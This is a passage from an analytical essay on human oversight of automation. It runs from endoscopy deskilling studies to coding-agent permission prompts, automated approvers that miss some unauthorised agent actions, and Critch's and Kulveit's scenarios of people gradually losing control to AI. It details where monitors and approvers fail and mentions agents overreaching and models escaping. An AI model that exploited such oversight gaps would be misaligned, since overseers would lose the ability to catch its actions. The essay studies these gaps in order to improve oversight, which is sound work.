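
### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine allows a more direct test, because hospitals can compare the same doctors before and after introducing AI. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. In 20 randomised trials, these tools raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

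*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how endoscopists performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

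These doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years, so it would be surprising if they had lost the ability to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may instead have searched less actively once they were used to having the machine point things out. The study can't separate the two explanations.

The study also can't show for certain that AI caused the fall. Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and the patients in the second group were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but a seasonal change or some other difference between patients could still have contributed. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects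 on clinical reasoning, treats the finding as an early signal.

A larger and better-designed trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

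| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced group, the Norwegian confidence interval is consistent with a fall from about 28% to 23%, which is not far from the Polish result. The Polish doctors may also have missed mainly small adenomas, since the number of advanced ones held steady. The Norwegian measure leaves out small polyps, so a similar decline there could have gone unrecorded. Three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, so the evidence about beginners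 is limited.

Some evidence even suggests that doctors can learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists' later work and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another team's results on experience with AI a "reassuring signal". This makes sense because the tool points at something the doctor can then examine herself. A planner who receives a finished schedule doesn't get that chance to learn, so these results offer little reassurance about the railway or the depot.

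### Whether the pair does better than the machine alone

A supervisor with fading skills might still be worth having if she and the machine together did better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

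The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, little better than guessing, while the AI managed 73%. Together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone, because people overruled some of its correct answers. People who know a subject well can probably tell when to trust the machine and when to trust themselves, while others have to guess.

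As AI improves, more workplaces will resemble the hotel reviews. But Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a supervisor who slightly lowers the pair's average accuracy could still justify her salary by preventing one disaster. Experiments with a few hundred ordinary cases would rarely include such a case.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators want to take manual control anyway. She knew of a plant where managers had to be there at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. A company might treat this as disobedience, as Amazon does when its warehouse managers evade the staffing software, but running the process by hand also keeps operators able to take over.

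The evidence that practice helps is mixed. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on randomly chosen days, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended, but their unaided detection apparently still fell. In the 747 simulator, pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training used a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already pointed out that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, and recommended that they teach general ways of solving problems instead of set responses.

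Practice is more likely to help if people make the whole decision themselves and somebody checks the result. Once a month, a planning office could have its staff draw up one night's schedule without the software and then compare it with the software's version. Staff would practise the skill they need when the software fails, and a difference between the schedules might reveal a rule missing from the software. The cost is hard to justify because the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they give people the least practice during normal work.

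### Planted errors and better displays

Planting errors keeps people alert and measures the share they catch. Airport security software does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose a depot adds two faulty job proposals a day to the 200 that its planner approves, and withdraws them before they can take effect. If she has caught 80 of the 100 planted errors after 50 working days, her true catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between about 72% and 88%. This estimate is rough and takes ten working weeks to get, but it is better than none.

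Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people made the decisions themselves and then checked the computer, so they performed worse with its help than without it. Planted errors carry some of that risk. If the program makes two real errors a day, planting two more doubles the number the planner sees. Telling the planner immediately afterwards which errors were tests should limit the loss of trust. The bigger weakness is that whoever invents the errors will tend to choose ones that people already know to look for.

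A better display can help when people overlook information they already have. Olson reports a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. For implementation conflicts, the most useful display would probably list everything a proposal changes, including what it deletes. Explanations are a less certain remedy, because a convincing explanation of a bad proposal could make an approver less inclined to look for alternatives.

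In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are sceptical of the standard remedies. They extend Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. Bainbridge herself gave the example of companies that train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

Budzyń and colleagues call for studies of explainable AI and of "cognitive forcing", which makes a person think before accepting the machine's answer, for example by recording her own judgement first. Cognitive forcing would suit a doctor reading one scan better than a planner with hundreds of jobs. The recent colonoscopy studies tested what happens when doctors use AI or lose it, but they did not compare remedies. An employer choosing between these measures therefore still has to rely largely on reasoning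 and its own trials.

### Removing the check

If a supervisor stops few errors, the organisation can consider doing without her approval. The decision depends on the errors she stops and on the good decisions she spoils. As before, let *h* be the harmful share of the machine's decisions and *c* the catch rate. Let *f* be the share of good decisions that she wrongly reverses, *L* the cost of a harmful decision that gets through, and *M* the cost of a good decision reversed. Leaving aside her wages, the check is worth keeping if

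*h* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *h*) × *f* × *M*.

Here is an invented case in which the reviewer catches 40% of harmful decisions and wrongly reverses 3% of good ones.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Machine wrong 5% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions she stops | 20 | 4 |
| Good decisions she reverses | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| How many times worse a harmful decision must be to justify the check | 1.4 | 7.4 |

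The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but with the better machine she has fewer errors to stop and just as many chances to interfere. Missing a defective vial does so much more harm than wasting a good one that checking vials would easily be justified, but checking a forecast of kettle sales probably wouldn't be.

If the approval step is removed, people can still set limits, examine a sample afterwards and deal with the cases the machine flags, which would give them more time for each case they see. Bainbridge also favoured automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she opposed building the plant.

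Article 14 appears to leave room for this. Apart from the double check on remote identification, it does not require a person to approve each decision, and it allows oversight to vary with the risk and the setting. But the overseer must be able to reverse the output in any particular situation. A lender that no longer reviewed every loan refusal would still need somebody who could reopen an individual case, with enough information and skill to reach a different answer from the machine's.

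## Coding agents: from approving each command to stepping in when needed

The studies of pilots and endoscopists each tested at most 30 people. Coding agents, which write and change software, make much larger studies possible because they log every time a person approves an action, refuses one or interrupts. Anthropic has used these logs to study how hundreds of thousands of people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI has published figures on a similar agent, Codex.

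### Where the permission prompt comes in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery. The agent searches for the relevant code, edits it and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. Once the tests pass, it reports back, and the developer sends a correction or a new request. A turn is one request and the work that follows from it. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and the agent takes around ten actions per turn on average, sometimes more than 100.

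Under Claude Code's original default settings, the agent could read files freely, but before changing a file or running most commands, it showed the developer a permission prompt with the proposed action and waited for her approval. This is management by consent, applied to single steps instead of a whole schedule.

The approval prompt is a separate check from reviewing the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data without leaving any trace in that code. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, perhaps because the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The sample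 does not represent developers in general, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

Many approval prompts also give the developer little to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, found that prompts about file edits and plans show the most information, while prompts about single commands, which are the majority, show the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a developer who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves everything inside the script.

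### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced Claude Code users let it run without approving each action more often, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

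This pattern supports the idea that users move from approving to monitoring. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, which is rarely necessary when they approve each action in advance. But to reach 750 sessions in the five months before the study, a user had to start about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning. Anthropic adds that new users start with manual approval because it is the default, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

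The figures do not show that the monitoring works, because that would require knowing how many turns contained something a person should have stopped and how often someone did stop it. The reasons for interrupting help only a little. Claude classified these, along with its own reasons for stopping, in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why people interrupt Claude Code | Share | Why Claude Code stops by itself | Share |
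|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| It is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They have enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They want to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
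| To change what they asked for | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of the corrections in the first row may have prevented damage, but most of the other interruptions concern speed or convenience. To step in, a developer also has to be watching at the right moment. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the agent may finish while the developer answers an email. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

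Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. But among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic counts that as progress too. Both interpretations are reasonable, so the number of interventions, whether high or low, is not evidence of good supervision without some measure of what the supervisors missed.

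The agent's own questions are another safeguard. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can partly recognise when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Like Waymo's cars, it will not ask for help when it is wrong but has no doubts.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should instead consider whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This is a fair objection to approval that is only a formality. But the evidence comes almost entirely from software, which developers can usually test before release. A nurse or a lawyer might not be able to catch an agent's mistakes as easily before they do harm.

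### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's expertise study covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and when the work was finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

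This is almost the reverse of what happened at Hong Kong's railway, where software took over the planning and engineers still decided how to do the work. It may also help explain why developers pay little attention to permission prompts. To answer a prompt, they have to judge a command, which is part of the work they have mostly handed over.

The percentages give every decision equal weight, though, whether it is naming a variable or deleting a folder. A person could therefore make 80% of the execution decisions and still leave the one dangerous choice to the agent.

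Knowledge of the subject still seems to matter. Each request from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. The classifier could verify success, for instance through passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by people rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate of verified success was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. It counted users correcting Claude more than Claude corrected them as a sign of expertise, so a session that was going badly may have made its user look less expert.

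### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The software engineer Osmani (2026) describes the same problem in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, writing that all approvals come to feel alike, whatever they are for.

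Approval fatigue is plausible, but the 93% alone can't demonstrate it. Here are three invented users who each answer 1,000 prompts and approve 930.

| | Careful user | Inattentive user | User who misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 70 | 350 | 2 |
| Harmful proposals refused | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Good proposals refused | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Harmful proposals approved | 0 | 280 | 2 |

The careful user catches every bad proposal, the inattentive user catches a fifth of them, and the third user catches none but has an agent that rarely makes one. Telling these users apart requires knowing how many of the proposals were bad.

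Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%, but also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Attention alone doesn't explain the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates, because a developer may reject a safe plan if she wants something different, but may not care which command the agent uses to list some files.

The same article describes a better test, with a planted error. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

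That is strong evidence of inattention, although the exact figures would probably differ in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and developers would presumably catch even fewer subtle ones.

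### Letting another model approve

In 2026 both companies introduced automated approvers, which answer most permission requests in the user's place. Anthropic's version, auto mode, allows routine actions without a check, such as reading files and making edits within the project, which the user can review and undo later. A separate AI model is given the user's messages and any other proposed action, and assesses whether the action could do harm and whether the user authorised it.

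The check has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first has flagged. If the approver blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

Anthropic tested the approver on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. Adding the second stage raised the share of these that the approver missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52. Vial inspection machines involve the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

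The approver missed nine of only 52 such actions, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. An approver with a long-run miss rate at either end of that range could miss nine of 52 by chance. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly 200 cases.

Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreaching that nobody noticed. The set also can't be used for a fair comparison with human reviewers, because they had by definition caught every action that an employee refused.

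Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on what the approver replaces. For someone who has turned off all permission prompts, and so stops none of these actions, an approver that stops 83 of every 100 is a large gain. But a developer who reads every prompt might stop, say, 95 of every 100, and Anthropic accepts that switching to the approver is arguably a step backwards for such a person.

The later experiment compares testers with auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89.0%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, so an organisation gains very little by keeping an inattentive person as a second check.

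Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. To support the change, it also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but a model graded the harm and users had chosen their own mode. Because the comparison covered only flagged sessions, the percentages do not show how common harm is in ordinary sessions.

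OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks actions that would take an agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

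In separate tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreaching. OpenAI treats the 99.1% as a sign of usability, whereas Anthropic treats its users' 97% approval rate as a sign of carelessness. An approval rate supports neither conclusion unless somebody also tests the approver on requests it should refuse. The two companies used different cases for those tests, so the results do not show which approver is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

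In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an approver that observes a command's effects in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to allow it. In their own tests, it let through less harm than six existing systems.

### Setting limits in advance

A company can also reduce permission prompts by setting limits in advance on what the agent may do. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use. The remaining prompts concern actions outside those limits, so the developer has more reason to read them.

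How well limits work depends on the people who write them. According to Anthropic, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have a standing rule that allows any command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. A developer tired of prompts can easily approve a whole category of commands to stop one interruption. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, therefore advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

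They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreaching than either alternative, so we shouldn't assume that someone who sets limits in advance will do better than a tired approver. Facility managers had similar trouble when they tried to list every unacceptable condition for the cooling controllers. A sandbox that technical staff set up once for everybody may be safer than rules that each user writes.

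### When people review the finished code

Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main version of the software. A person who approves none of an agent's commands can therefore still check the result. Agents also produce more code for people to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and attribute an increase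 of roughly 1.5 times to the tools, though the developers chose when to start using them.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, on the assumption that both cover the same period.

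| | Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Of the 310 that replaced them by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than ever in total, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the extra work seems to have gone mainly into the kind of review that takes the least time.

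The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. Developers undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and these measures also miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Agents may have made fewer errors per change while reviewers caught a smaller share of them, so that about as many got through.

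Human review has also declined at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and 46% on the rest. At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Review there declined for all code, whether or not AI had written it.

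### More code than releases

More merged code does not necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers using automatic code completion, agents that work alongside them, or agents that work alone.

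| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. For a simplified version with a single stage, let *A* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort that turns it into releases, and both equal 1 at the start. If they matter equally, output is

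(½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%. With 2.8 times as much code and twice the human effort, output would rise to about 2.3 times its original level.

The estimates fit this explanation but don't prove it. A release can contain more changes than before, so 30% more releases could deliver more than 30% more software. Developers may also have had no reason to release more often. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not, which suggests that there is also a limit beyond the developers' control.

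If human review is the bottleneck, a company can let changes wait, add reviewers or have people read a smaller share of the code. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly chose the third option. They recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company could also estimate what the automated reviewers miss by having experienced developers check a random sample of the changes that only software reviewed, as medicine manufacturers do with accepted vials.

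## AI laboratories: safety review when AI does much of the research

The companies that make coding agents also use them to build their next models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at leading AI companies. Safety reviewers at these laboratories judge whether a model may continue training, whether staff may use it, and whether customers may have it. Some writers on AI risk expect competition to reduce such human approval to a formality, in laboratories and in the rest of the economy.

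### How competition could hollow out approval

Critch (2021) tells a story about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends profitable decisions to managers. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another because they negotiate faster, and within a few years they replace almost all their human workers. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. The companies still have boards, but the board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the companies aren't serving them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down, and the companies eventually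 use up resources that people need to survive.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The story ends the same way each time, because competition favours whoever removes the slowest step, which is usually a person. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off, no matter who is in front. Correcting one company or switching off one AI system would therefore not be enough.

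*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might lose influence even if no AI tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government funded by taxes needs productive citizens, and its soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage, and oversight boards might remain but have little real control. The loss of influence would also spread, since companies that grow rich through automation can spend the money lobbying for more automation.

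Human approval becomes a formality in this way only if automated units outpace supervised ones. Suppose two companies improve their products in cycles, and one adds two weeks of human review to each cycle.

| Machine's work per cycle | Cycles a year without review | Cycles a year with review | Speed of the company that reviews, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 5.2 | 4.3 | 83% |
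| 2 weeks | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| Half a week | 104 | 20.8 | 20% |

The review takes two weeks in every row, but the company gives up far more by waiting once the machine is fast. The example leaves out the benefit of reviewing, which can keep the company from shipping a dangerous fault and losing time when it has to withdraw the product.

The argument also depends on each handover making sense to the people who agree to it, which would allow people to lose control without anyone deciding that they should. A manager whose last twenty reviews found nothing has good reason to shorten the next one, much as Amazon's planners had reason to enforce the staffing software's recommendations.

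Finally, people have to lose the means of reversing what they have done. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills as soon as they believe AI will take over the work, possibly years before it does, so people lose knowledge. They also lose leverage, because a workforce that the company no longer needs can't credibly threaten to strike, and a board whose company needs speed to survive can't credibly threaten to switch off the AI.

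### Replies to the argument

One objection is that Critch's companies must contain badly aligned AI, since an automated chief executive that did what its owners wanted would tell them what was going wrong. Critch answers that the owners might order it not to consult them. In his scenario, the chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to carry on. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards never reach an agreement. This account is convincing about how an approver might give up her role voluntarily, but less so about why the boards could never agree, given how much they would all stand to lose.

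*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, argues that the dozens of people who control the few leading AI countries and companies would have strong reasons to agree on limits if truthful AI advisers warned them of a catastrophe. Because they deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish a rival that broke the agreement. The critic finds it much more plausible that those few people end up with nearly all the power than that everyone loses it. Disempowerment of everyone, even though AI does what its developers intend, seems to the critic about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

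The critic also thinks that people could respond to a gradual loss of control as it happened, and that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good for them. Medicine inspection supports the second claim on a small scale, since patients gain nothing from a human inspector who misses more particles than the machine. But people can respond to a loss of control only if somebody is measuring it. They might not measure it because, in the critic's own strongest version of the argument, they may prefer AI products that flatter them and play down the danger.

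In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers or voters who expect to lose control to AI may organise long before they lose it. Jedlička doesn't assume that the result would be peaceful.

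The laboratories are a good test of the reply about coordination because they are few and their leaders know one another. The results so far are mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the frontier AI companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a global pause in June. Critch's boards are in much the same position, since each wants a general slowdown but is unwilling to stop alone.

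### How much of the research people still steer

If automated research units were already outpacing supervised ones, a laboratory that uses a lot of AI should be speeding up. Google DeepMind looked for such an acceleration in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

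The two findings are consistent. If all code changes took the same time, and AI instantly completed the 12% that need no person but didn't speed up the other 88%, the whole job would go only about 14% faster. AI presumably speeds up the other changes too, but the gain is limited by the time a person needs to understand each one.

The 88% figure measures whether people were involved, not how well they supervised. A developer who types a one-line request and accepts whatever comes back counts as having steered the change, as does one who rejects three drafts and rewrites the fourth. As with pull requests, the number of changes also matters, because the number that nobody steers can grow much faster than their percentage. Kulveit and colleagues want institutions to track how many important decisions AI makes, and Google's figure is a useful start. Outsiders would learn more from it if Google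 published it regularly and separated requests from reviews.

Six weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, lists the work involved: designing models, tuning their settings, generating training data and finding bugs. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu said people would keep oversight of the process, and he did not claim that it runs by itself.

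Both accounts can be true. AI may contribute a great deal to each model without making the whole research programme much faster, and the October assessment came before the last three of the four releases. Companies also have reason to find little rapid self-improvement in a safety report, where it counts as a risk, and executives have reason to find a lot of it when discussing new products. The October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on measurements, but it applies to a single moment, and the first premise of Critch's argument could become true within a year of being found false.

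### What OpenAI's reviewers can stop

OpenAI has given its staff more formal powers to hold a model back. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

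A safety case gives the reviewer specific claims to challenge. Suppose a team wants employees to use a new model and claims that it can't escape from the computers it runs on. The team might support this with a list of everything the model can reach, the results of deliberate attempts to break out, and an account of who would notice an escape. A reviewer who doubts the list can ask for a check of the network and refuse approval until it's done. Without the written argument, she might have only a good average score and a colleague's assurance.

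The order of the stages also matters because a laboratory can learn from each one before it allows the next, as ENEOS Materials did with its controller. The step from research to staff use is riskier than it looks, because a model that employees use to write training code can affect its successors before any customer has seen it.

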